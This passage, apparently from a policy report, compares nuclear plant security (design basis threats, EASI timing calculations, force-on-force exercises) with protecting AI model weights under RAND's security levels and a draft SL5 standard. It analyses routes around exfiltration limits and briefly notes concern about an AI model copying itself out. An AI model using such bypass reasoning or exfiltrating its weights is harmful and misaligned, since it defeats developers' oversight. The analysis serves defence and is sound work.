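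At SL3, the developer's staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and several people must approve sensitive actions. The developer also runs an insider threat programme and has two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, with hardware that enforces the rules at critical points rather than software alone. The developer must also vet its investors. SL5 requires eight layers, supervised access for everyone, and a completely isolated network for all weights except the copies in production use. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

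Testing requirements also increase with each level. SL1 requires only internal reviews, and SL2 adds mandatory outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws. SL3 requires a well-funded, elite external red team that can see the developer's designs and code and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers with experience of intelligence agencies continually look for ways to extract the weights, and the developer runs automated and manual attempts to steal them.

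The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and hardly agreed at all about the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator that adopted the levels would therefore have the least expert support for the measures listed at the highest levels, which it would need most.

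### From a benchmark to a draft standard

RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and several later projects have tried to make them more exact. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers to the five levels, but bases its general expectation for protecting weights on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such as NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is a design for SL5 buildings that would run finished models and use devices that let data flow in only one direction.

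*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data centre firms, published the first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

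The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses. The overlay fills in this blank with every entrance to and exit from the areas that hold protected information. For other controls, it leaves the blank open and adds guidance. The overlay format makes it easy to see what SL5 adds to existing practice, but the overlay contains only part of the standard.

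It covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine the supply chain, five the purchase of systems and five the integrity of software and data. The other 13 cover access, configuration, device identity, buildings, programme management and staff. The selected controls take years to put in place. For example, a chip company has to design memory protection into a chip before manufacturing starts, so a developer that wants protected chips in 2028 has to ask for them well before then.

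Under the draft, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, including shielding against radio signals. Employees get one of five sensitivity levels. Only those with the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

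The drafters also go beyond RAND's original subject, theft, by aiming to prevent sabotage as well and by treating an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. This version has no measures specifically for such a model, but they expect the defences against states to overlap substantially with those needed against it.

Much of SL5 is still missing. A complete version would include most of the controls in existing government baselines for high-security systems, and later drafts are to show how these fit together. The drafters don't know whether private background checks can be good enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a state. They also don't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of current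 commercial chips don't try to protect them from physical attack.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A thief who can't get the weights might instead steal the methods that produced them, which are often much easier to carry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Participants in the study thought that even some of the most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

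They consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine groups. Most came from the earlier list, and six are new: coaxing information out of staff, leaks by former employees, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away. The experts judged several vectors, such as exposed passwords and leaks by former employees, feasible even for OC1 because they depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

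The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are designed to defend against the same five attacker classes and add to the measures for weights. They mainly work by dividing knowledge among employees so that nobody has all of it. At ISL2, this just means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 makes the divisions formal, and ISL4 enforces them with encryption. ISL4 also includes "canary traps", false information planted to reveal who is leaking. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected ideas, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that the upper levels would be effective and very costly, but disagreed about whether the ideas were worth the cost.

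A developer can aim for different security levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas. Protection of ideas would be harder to test. It is easier to tell whether a red team has a working copy of the weights than whether a tester who overheard half of a training method has stolen it. Ideas are also worth less to thieves who lack the computing power and skilled engineers to turn them into a model. Weights are therefore the better place to start applying nuclear practice.

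### A result or a list of controls

The five classes resemble a design basis threat in that they describe attackers without saying how likely an attack is. Otherwise the two differ in almost every respect:

| | Design basis threat | RAND's attacker classes |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The NRC, using intelligence reports and comments from industry | A private research organisation, using interviews and mostly public evidence |
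| What it specifies | One attacker for sabotage and one for theft, with their numbers, skills, weapons, equipment and inside help | Five attackers, with their numbers, skills, time, budget, infrastructure and access |
| What is secret | The number of attackers, the full list of weapons and the size of the bombs | Nothing in the definitions |
| What the company must do | Achieve a result, and also take certain measures | Nothing by law; each level has a result as its definition and a list of measures as its benchmark |
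| Who checks | The NRC, through inspections and mock attacks, which licensees are due to run themselves by 2028 | The developer, or someone it hires |

The lack of secrecy probably does little harm, because a thief who learns that a company has prepared for ten professionals with $1 million doesn't learn where its weaknesses are. The lack of anyone to check compliance is more serious. Mitch and colleagues found that compulsory security rules need four elements: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. RAND's levels are a draft of the security requirements.

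Each security level also sets two draft standards, a class of attackers to stop and a list of measures to put in place, and a developer can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a developer has every SL3 measure in place, including software to track copies of the weights, but an engineer once made a test copy on a server that the software doesn't cover. An auditor working from the list would see a sound policy and a working tool, but a red team might find the server and take the weights. A developer with an unusual system might also stop OC3 attackers without some of the listed measures. RAND accepts this and tells security teams to use the lists to inform their judgement, not replace it.

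A statement like "we are at SL3" could mean that the developer has taken the measures listed for SL3 or that it can stop the attackers SL3 describes. These claims need different tests. An auditor can check every measure on a list, and two auditors should get similar answers. Testing whether the developer can stop the attackers requires someone to attack, and any team can try only a few of the possible attacks. A regulator would also have to turn RAND's "likely" and "most" into a pass mark, because a system that stops nine of a red team's ten attempts has thwarted most of them but has still lost the weights.

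The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is detailed, but it relies much more on listing controls than on testing them. The NIST control on preventing data theft calls for organisations to carry out "exfiltration tests", which are attempts to get data out, at a frequency they choose. The draft adds a good deal about how to limit the data leaving an enclave, but it leaves the frequency blank and doesn't specify who should do the testing, with what resources, or what counts as a failure. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its buildings comply, and the draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

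There is an argument for the list at the top level, because nobody can stage a billion-dollar attack as a test, but an inspector can confirm that the isolated network exists. The argument is much weaker at SL3, where a large developer can easily afford a red team with ten people and $1 million.

### What developers promise and what they have reached

A developer that writes its own policy also chooses which attackers to defend against. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said it would judge its "ASL-3 Security Standard" by whether the weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, whose numbering is easy to confuse with RAND's.

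In the same version, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, and its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 might well not have covered such a person, so the two standards were not equivalent despite sharing a number. Anthropic could narrow its own standard by amending a footnote, whereas the nuclear industry couldn't get the NRC to remove the violent insider from its profile.

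Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the old version, it had promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its commitments make sense only if other developers match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. A RAND security level is among the measures that now depend on other developers doing the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies it as SL4, which Anthropic recommends to the industry along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. He also reads the new policy as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards and requiring Anthropic's own security to cover insiders, which would reverse at least part of the 2025 exclusion.

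Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for external review of those reports. Anthropic is honest about the problem of competition in separating them, but it proposes its strongest security target for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone, whereas a nuclear power plant must defend against the design basis threat whether or not other plants do.

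Other developers have at least taken an interest in the higher levels. The SL5 draft credits contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The contributors don't necessarily endorse all of the draft. The task force aims to make SL5 possible for developers that choose it, so taking part hasn't committed any of them to anything.

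Outsiders have little information about which security level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the task force, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of the leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some were well below the rest. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the information "is of course not publicly stated anywhere". The estimate dates from May 2025, so developers may have progressed since then, and it isn't clear whether she based it on the measures they had in place or on the attackers they could actually stop.

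*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, is more definite about the top level, stating that current best practice at the leading developers doesn't reach SL5. The institute expects that, on the present course, AI systems will automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The task force exists to promote SL5 and so has some reason to emphasise the gap, but RAND, which has no standard to promote, also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level.

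## Detection, delay and response at a plant and for a file

A nuclear plant's licensee plans its defence against the design basis threat in three steps. It works out what the attackers would have to destroy, traces the routes they could take to it, and arranges alarms, barriers and guards so that the guards arrive before the attackers finish. An AI developer could use the same steps and much the same timing calculation to protect its weights. But a thief can copy a file in minutes, and nobody may notice for months, so the developer has to find a substitute for the walls and open ground that slow attackers at a plant.

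### What the attackers have to destroy

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a plant's defence must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The licensee must be able at all times to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers as strong as those in the design basis threat.

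Reactors have backups, so wrecking one machine usually isn't enough to damage the core. The licensee therefore identifies its target sets, the minimum combinations of losses that would damage the core. In a very simple plant, either of two pumps might be able to cool the reactor, with both pumps powered from one switchboard. Attackers could succeed by destroying both pumps or the switchboard alone, so the plant has two target sets. The guards succeed if they protect the switchboard and at least one pump. Identifying target sets also shows the licensee where to spend money, since with a second switchboard in another building, destroying one would no longer be enough.

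The regulation lets the licensee choose how to find target sets but requires it to document the method. The licensee must also consider cyber attacks, presumably because a hacker who switched off one pump would leave the armed attackers with only the other to destroy. The guards' plan must account for any target-set equipment outside the fortified areas, and the licensee must check whether later changes to the plant alter the sets. For plants under a newer licensing system, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) offers an optional set of rules that requires "achievable" target sets, which probably means sets that the attackers in the profile could destroy. These details may change, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 to replace many prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones.

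### The route to the target

Vital equipment normally has to be inside a vital area, which is inside a larger protected area, so an intruder must get through at least two physical barriers to reach it. Sensors along the outer barrier must detect intruders before they get through it. Cameras there must provide live pictures and recordings from before and after each alarm, so that someone can see whether an attacker or an animal set it off.

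Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course text from the American government laboratory, explains how analysts draw the possible routes to a target on an adversary sequence diagram. The diagram shows the site as nested areas, from the land outside the fence to the target. A layer of doors, walls, fences and gates separates each area from the next, and each of these has its own chance of detecting an intruder and its own delay. A route passes through one of them in every layer, and a typical site has hundreds of routes.

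The analysts then look for the route on which the guards are least likely to arrive in time. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in July 2025, uses the result for that route as the measure of the whole design.

Delay helps the guards only after an alarm. If intruders spend ten minutes cutting through a wall that has no sensor, those ten minutes give the guards no extra time to respond. The critical detection point is the last place on a route where an alarm would still give the guards enough time to stop the intruders. An intruder who knows the site will try to avoid detection until that point and then move quickly.

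### Whether the guards arrive in time

The probability of interruption is the chance that the guards reach the attackers before they finish. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a way to estimate it on a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. The mathematics appears in full in a guide that Sandia prepared for the NRC the following year, Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*. For a route with one alarm:

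interruption = chance of detection × chance of communication × chance that the guards arrive in time

Communication here means that the alarm actually reaches the guards. To find the last factor, EASI compares the time the attackers still need with the time the guards take to respond. It treats both times as independent and as varying along a normal, bell-shaped curve:

z = (average time the attackers need − average response time) ÷ √(variance of the attackers' time + variance of the response time)

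The chance that the guards arrive in time is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. If the two averages are equal, z is 0 and the chance is one half. Sasser approximated this chance as e^(1.7z) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7z)), which is easier for a small computer to calculate.

When a route has several alarms, EASI calculates the chance that each one is the first to alert the guards. It multiplies that by the chance that the guards can then reach the intruders in time, and adds up the results.

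Sasser's sample plant shows that a site with good alarms can still be badly protected. A camera outside the building had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting the intruder, while alarms on the two locked doors each had a 97 per cent chance. The probability of interruption was 0.352, which Sasser considered inadequate. An intruder who set off the alarm on the outer door needed another 3.6 minutes on average, and the guards needed 4, so the door alarms usually came too late. Cutting the response time to 3 minutes raised the probability of interruption to about 0.88, while raising the camera's chance of detection to 80 per cent increased it only to 0.751. A barrier that held the intruder in the hallway for about two minutes, instead of half a minute, would have brought it close to 0.9.

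The guards still have to stop the attackers once they arrive. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that they do, by killing or capturing the attackers or making them give up. System effectiveness is the product of the two:

effectiveness = interruption × neutralisation

### An example with invented figures

Suppose an alarm has a 0.9 chance of detecting the attackers and a 0.95 chance of reaching the guards. The attackers then need another 360 seconds to finish, and the guards need 300 seconds to arrive. Each time has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its mean. Guards who arrive in time win 85 per cent of fights.

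The chance that the guards receive an alarm is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The standard deviations of 108 and 90 seconds combine to about 141, so z is 60 ÷ 141, or about 0.43. On the normal curve, this gives the guards about a 67 per cent chance of arriving in time. The probability of interruption is therefore about 0.57, and effectiveness is about 0.48. Sasser's approximation would make each about 0.01 higher. The attackers would succeed in slightly more than half of such attacks, even though the guards are on average a minute faster.

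The owner could add a barrier that takes 120 seconds to break through, or find a way to get the guards there 120 seconds sooner:

| | Original | With the barrier | With faster guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the attackers need after the alarm | 360 seconds | 480 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Response time | 300 seconds | 300 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Chance that the guards arrive in time | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
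| Interruption | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Effectiveness | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Faster guards do better here partly because the spread is assumed to be always 30 per cent of the average, which makes a shorter time more predictable. The results for the barrier also depend on applying the 30 per cent to the whole 480 seconds. If the barrier's delay varies independently of the rest, some of the variation cancels out, and the figures become about 0.76 and 0.65.

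No barrier could raise the probability of interruption above 0.855 in this example, because the guards receive no alarm in about one attack in seven. If the same alarm went off when the attackers needed only 60 more seconds to finish, the probability would be less than 0.01.

### What the formula leaves out

EASI calculates the result for one route, which the analyst has to choose. It assumes the guards who arrive can at least delay the attackers until more help comes. Its inputs are also less certain than their decimal places imply. The IAEA recommends collecting detection rates and delay times from tests, but accepts expert judgement where there is no test data.

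Multiplying the two probabilities is also a problem because they probably depend on each other. A guard who waits for colleagues before going to the target is more likely to win the fight but less likely to arrive in time. By 2007, the slides for Sandia's course described combining a route's interruption figure with a rough estimate of neutralisation as a "now-discredited" method, and the course used it only because the proper one took too long to teach. Analysts now write out a detailed attack scenario and simulate all of it.

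Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, reported a trial of this at the Monticello plant in Minnesota. Software played out each attack up to 250 times and used probabilities to decide whether someone noticed an intruder, who fired and who was hit. The researchers then reduced the share of wins to allow for the limited number of runs:

effectiveness = (wins ÷ runs) × (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × √runs))

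Even 250 wins in 250 runs therefore score only 96.8 per cent. The plant's actual results are secret. The trial has some weaknesses as evidence because the plant's owner wrote the attack scenarios and one of the paper's authors worked for the company whose software the trial used. Pickrell and colleagues do say that anyone using such software should check it against live exercises.

They want the NRC to set a minimum score, which plants could choose to use. At present a plant generally can't change its security plan in a way that makes it less effective, so a voluntary improvement can become a permanent obligation, and owners hesitate to make one. A minimum score would remove that worry, but it would also let a plant that scores well above the minimum cut its security until it only just passed. A regulator of AI developers would face the same choice, and would need to make it before developers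 had spent much on security that they might want to undo.

### Applying the steps to weights

For a thief, the target set is one complete, usable copy of the weights. Each extra copy therefore gives thieves another place to steal from, whereas redundant equipment at a plant, such as a second cooling pump, makes sabotage harder. The developer has to list the copies on its training computers, in its backups and in every data centre that serves users, and any that engineers have made for testing. It also has to keep the list up to date, much as a licensee does when it alters a plant.

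Encryption makes the target set larger, because the thief then needs both the file and the key. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls that computer may be able to read them. One proposal for dealing with this weakness is confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep data secure while the computer is working on it. Another is a tamper-resistant hardware module built to hold the weights. The more than 20 experts and officials consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked these fourth and eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. The ranking reflects what they would like the industry to work on and doesn't show that developers have either in place.

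The developer can draw the routes the way a plant does. A thief might go from the internet to an employee's account, then to the internal network and the servers that hold the weights, and would then have to get the data out. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) set some precedent for this by trying to analyse physical and computer weaknesses in one framework. It found that the more useful method for analysing a facility was the one that could identify the attacker's preferred route.

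Testers can measure the delay a wall provides by timing people as they cut through it with power tools. It is much harder to measure the delay each layer of a network provides. A skilled attacker may need months to defeat a software barrier, but can often do that work at home on another copy of the same software, then break into the developer's system in seconds. Those months don't count as delay because nothing the attacker does at home can set off the developer's alarms.

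In the IAEA guidance, the chance of detection depends on the chance that a sensor reacts and the chance that someone correctly works out why. AI developers may find the second part harder. A person climbing a fence at night is obviously suspicious, but AI researchers routinely move very large files. If software flagged 95 per cent of thefts and staff recognised only half of those as thefts, the chance of detection would be 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 per cent.

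Hackers may also attack the alarm system. The IAEA wants nuclear sites to test what would happen if intruders tampered with alarms or camera signals and sent false data to the alarm station. This would be an unusually sophisticated attack at a plant, but an AI developer's alarms run on the same kind of computers that the thief is already breaking into.

However, a developer can respond much faster than a plant, because nobody has to run across a site and software can cut a connection within seconds of an alarm. But a false alarm may cut off paying customers or stop an expensive training run. A company that wants to avoid this will have a person decide, and the response may then take hours. Cutting the connection also doesn't remove the intruder, who may have another way out. For a developer, neutralisation means finding and closing all of the intruder's ways in, and the developer may never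 be sure it has found them all.

### When the copy has left

Copying a model leaves the original in place and working, so the developer may discover the theft only through other evidence. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for more than a year. If a thief finishes copying on the first day and the developer finds out a year later, the probability of interruption is zero.

Police can search for stolen plutonium, and the IAEA publishes separate guidance on locating and recovering lost nuclear material. But a thief can easily copy a stolen file, so even if the police seized a computer with the weights on it, nobody could show that it held the only copy. After a late alarm, the developer can still warn the government, find out how the thief got in and protect its next model. It can't get the weights back, though, so any defence meant to stop the theft has to work before the copy is complete.

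A thief can also copy a model's weights over several attempts. If guards drive saboteurs away from a reactor, the next group has to start again at the fence, but a thief who has copied half the weights before the developer cuts the connection keeps that half. Unless the developer changes the model in the meantime, the thief needs only the rest, so the next attempt requires less copying time and the developer has less time to stop it.

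### Using the size of the file

The weights of a large model can run to terabytes, and AI Frontiers notes that copying them is still trivial for someone with "unthrottled access". A developer can make the size matter by limiting how fast data may leave the computers that hold the weights. The time needed is the size of the file in bits divided by the number of bits allowed out each second. A file of 2 terabytes contains 16 trillion bits:

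| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

A limit of this kind delays the thief, as the barrier did in the earlier example. Suppose the developer's security team needs eight hours to investigate an alarm and cut the connection. At either of the two fastest rates, the thief would finish first even if the alarm went off immediately. At 10 megabits per second, an alarm on the eighteenth day would still be early enough. The team can therefore plan for several people to miss the theft before one notices it, which is more realistic than relying on perfect detection.

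The thief can reduce the delay by shrinking the file. Storing each weight with a quarter as many digits would cut the delay from 18.5 days to 4.6, though it usually makes a model somewhat worse. A patient thief might instead take only 1 megabit per second, which would hide the theft among ordinary traffic but take about six months. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt theft of nuclear material from protracted theft, in which an employee takes a little at a time. The developer therefore needs to limit the rate at which data leaves and also track the total over weeks and months.

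Developers disclose little about their limits on outbound data. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights. It hoped eventually to lower them enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long the limits would delay a thief.

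### Ways around a data limit

An employee could walk out with the weights on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold two terabytes. Carrying it to the car park takes a few minutes whatever the limit on the network, so the developer has to rely on other measures, such as reducing the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the most advanced models. According to the same article, the US National Security Agency responded to the 2013 leaks by its contractor Edward Snowden by requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a two-person rule in the vital areas of nuclear plants, but only in response to specific, credible information about a threat.

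A compromised supplier could undermine the limit. If someone has tampered with the device that limits the data rate, it may report 10 megabits per second while letting much more through. A supplier's maintenance connection may also bypass the device.

The limit also becomes weaker as the developer uses more sites. With 20 data centres, each holding a full copy and each allowing out 10 megabits per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and finish in about 22 hours. The developer also needs to send new models to those sites, and each delivery would take 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. It could send encrypted drives by courier instead, or use a faster connection for deliveries, but thieves would then try to use that connection too.

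A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers to users, but text takes up little space, so the limit can still be fairly low. For example, a hypothetical data centre that produces a million tokens per second at four bytes each sends out 32 megabits per second. If a thief could disguise the weights as answers and use that whole flow, copying 2 terabytes would take nearly six days. Images and video need much more data, so a developer that serves them would have to allow a higher rate or monitor those servers more closely.

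Finally, a thief can learn from a model's answers. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its outputs. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distillation from an OpenAI model. Researchers have also recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it queries. These methods don't normally produce a full copy of the weights, but they can be useful to a competitor, and they work through the same connection that paying customers use. In April 2025 Nevo knew of no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that nobody could extract its weights.

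A data limit is therefore most useful against an outside hacker who has broken into the servers and has to send the file out over the network. This is an important case, and the limit still helps if the hacker has defeated every defense on the way in.

### Theft of nuclear material as the closer parallel

Nuclear thieves have to get out of a site as well as in, so analysts trace routes in both directions. Sandia National Laboratories explains that a site with 100 ways in has 10,000 combinations of a way in and a way out. Guards can stop the thief during either entry or exit.

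The extra time can make a large difference. Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a student exercise, uses an invented reactor whose guards take 146 seconds to respond and have a 0.54 chance of interrupting a saboteur. This rises to 0.88 if they respond in 90 seconds, and to 0.99 if the target also has two more minutes of protection. Against a thief who wants fresh fuel, the guards have a 0.99 chance without either improvement. The thief needs over three minutes to break through a vault wall, 120 seconds to take the fuel and 140 seconds to leave the site. If the theft were complete as soon as the thief reached the fuel, the same method and inputs would give the guards a chance of about 0.86.

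A thief who reaches the model weights still has to send them out over the developer's network connection. If the connection is fast, the thief has almost succeeded on reaching the file, and the problem resembles sabotage of a plant, where the attacker only has to reach the target. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the thief is still sending the file more than two weeks later. The problem is therefore more like theft from a plant for a developer that limits its outgoing data than for one that doesn't.

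Thefts of nuclear material often involve insiders, and thefts of model weights might too, but some of the nuclear measures against insiders don't work for weights. Nuclear sites keep records of how much material they have, where it is and who moves it, and the IAEA treats these records as part of the defence against theft. Staff can check the material against the records and notice if some is missing. An AI developer can keep equally good records of its copies, but a thief can copy the weights and leave every recorded copy in place, so the developer has to record what leaves the building instead. Nuclear sites can also use radiation detectors to catch someone carrying material out, but a drive full of weights looks the same as an empty one.

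Sabotage is in one way the better comparison. A government may still recover stolen plutonium before anyone makes a bomb, but nothing can be recovered once the core has melted or the copy is complete. For thefts that must be stopped earlier, Sandia National Laboratories describes a stricter goal of interrupting the thief before the material leaves its place. Analysts who adopt this goal ignore the thief's escape route entirely. A developer could set itself the equivalent goal of keeping intruders from reading the weights. The 18.5 days would then be a margin in case that failed, and the developer wouldn't count them when deciding whether its other defences were good enough.

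## How a force-on-force exercise is run

A plant's timing calculations depend on estimates of how well its alarms work and how its guards behave. A force-on-force exercise tests the defence with people on the actual site. NRC staff wrote in February 2026 that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that don't show up in security plans or other documents. For example, inspectors have watched how guards move around a site and advised plants on how to stop them from shooting one another.

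The exercises run in three-year cycles, and the eighth began on January 1, 2026. From about 2014 the NRC led two exercises at each plant per cycle, down from three. The NRC (2025) then rewrote its procedure so that it leads only one. It also watches one of the annual exercises that licensees run themselves. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to change the system again.

### Notice and planning

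Plant operators know in advance when the mock attack will happen. In 2006 they got ten weeks' notice, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). They need the time to staff two complete guard forces, one to fight the mock attackers and one to protect the plant from real ones. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* also gives safety as a reason for the notice, presumably because armed guards who mistook the exercise for a real attack might shoot someone.

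The drawback is that the plant can prepare. Before 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, owners strengthened their security ahead of the exercises. A real attacker would probably face only the plant's usual security.

NRC inspectors make two visits. During the first, the planning week, they tour the site, study the licensee's written protective strategy and hold tabletop drills. In these, specialists use a mock-up of the plant to talk through a series of attacks. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, they consider how many defenders there are, where they stand and what the police would do. The inspectors use the weaknesses they find to choose a target set and write a scenario. At the simple plant in the earlier example, they could send the attackers after the switchboard or both pumps.

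The mock attackers turn the scenario into a detailed mission plan, which the inspectors have to approve. The licensee then receives the plan and has two weeks (three from 2027) to work out the sequence of events and what the referees, called controllers, will do. During this time the attackers rehearse, and the licensee can object that part of the scenario is unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

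Some of the licensee's staff know the plan, but the guards who will fight are not supposed to. The NRC simplified slightly in a 2013 blog post when it described the target as a secret known only to the intruders and the inspection team. The secrecy also depends on the staff who know, called "trusted agents", who sign an agreement not to tell anyone outside their group. The NRC tries to keep their number as small as it can.

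The attackers in the design basis threat may have help from an insider, and the mock attackers have some of the advantages that an insider would provide. Their plan draws on the inspectors' tours and the plant's own description of its defence, and they have clearance to see safeguards information. The details of each exercise are also safeguards information, so outsiders can't judge how closely the mock attackers' knowledge matches what a real insider could tell them.

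### The mock attack

On the night of the exercise, each security post has a guard on regular duty, a second guard who is taking part, and a controller. Participants wear sensors that register hits, and their weapons fire blanks and laser bursts (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The laser equipment, known as MILES, was originally a military training system, and the NRC began trying it at power plants in 2003.

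Participants have to simulate explosives and the breaching of barriers, because lasers can't reproduce them. A controller might, for example, hold the attackers at a door for as long as it would take to break through it. Controllers also enforce the rules, decide who won an encounter when it isn't clear, call time-outs for safety and settle arguments. Poor decisions by controllers can spoil the result. In 2006 GAO recommended reducing the artificial features of the exercises. According to GAO's later record of the recommendation, the NRC issued a guideline that summer setting out the controllers' responsibilities.

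NRC inspectors watch from vantage points while contractors follow the attackers. The inspectors know where each guard should start and how long the guard should take to reach the next position after an alarm. If a guard arrives too early or goes somewhere unexpected, someone may have leaked the scenario. An NRC manager admitted to the agency's Office of the Inspector General that his team couldn't see everything. He also said that guards work out the target partway through from how the attackers move, though he didn't think this changed the outcome. Guards in a real attack could presumably do the same.

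In 2013 the NRC repeated the attacks over three days and nights, with different methods and targets. It now leads only one exercise per cycle, so it learns less. If the attackers go for the switchboard, nobody finds out whether the guards could have protected the pumps. In February 2026, NRC staff asked the commissioners to return to two exercises. They argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack. A second exercise would also be useful if bad weather or a mistake ruined the first. The commissioners decided to keep the single exercise.

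### The composite adversary force

Until 2004 the mock attackers were a mix of the plant's own guards, guards from other plants and local police. The NRC (2004) thought they did their best. But in its trial exercises after September 11, some didn't attack as well as a trained terrorist team would, which isn't surprising because a guard's job is to defend.

The agency's staff considered hiring 40 full-time employees to play the attackers, or borrowing people from another federal agency. They instead recommended a pool of guards from across the industry. Members would serve for two or three years and then return to their plants, where they could teach their colleagues how attackers think. The commissioners agreed in December 2003.

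The industry had not wanted a single team because it worried that a permanent force would become skilled enough to exceed the design basis threat. This concern had some merit, since the NRC was planning about 22 exercises a year and no terrorist group could practise on that many nuclear plants. But the profile describes attackers who are well trained and know what to destroy, so an inexperienced team would probably have fallen short of it.

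The result was the composite adversary force, which the industry group NEI manages. The NRC wrote standards for the fitness, training and knowledge of attack tactics of the force's members. Two power companies, Entergy and NextEra, now manage a second force, and since 2019 other licensees have been able to propose their own forces for NRC approval.

Active-duty members of US special operations forces join the inspection team. They help to write the scenarios, advise the mock attackers and help the inspectors assess the guards. They also give an independent opinion of how well the attackers performed. This opinion is important because weak attackers make a plant's security look better than it is, and the score alone wouldn't show that the attackers were weak.

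### When the attackers' employer also guarded the plants

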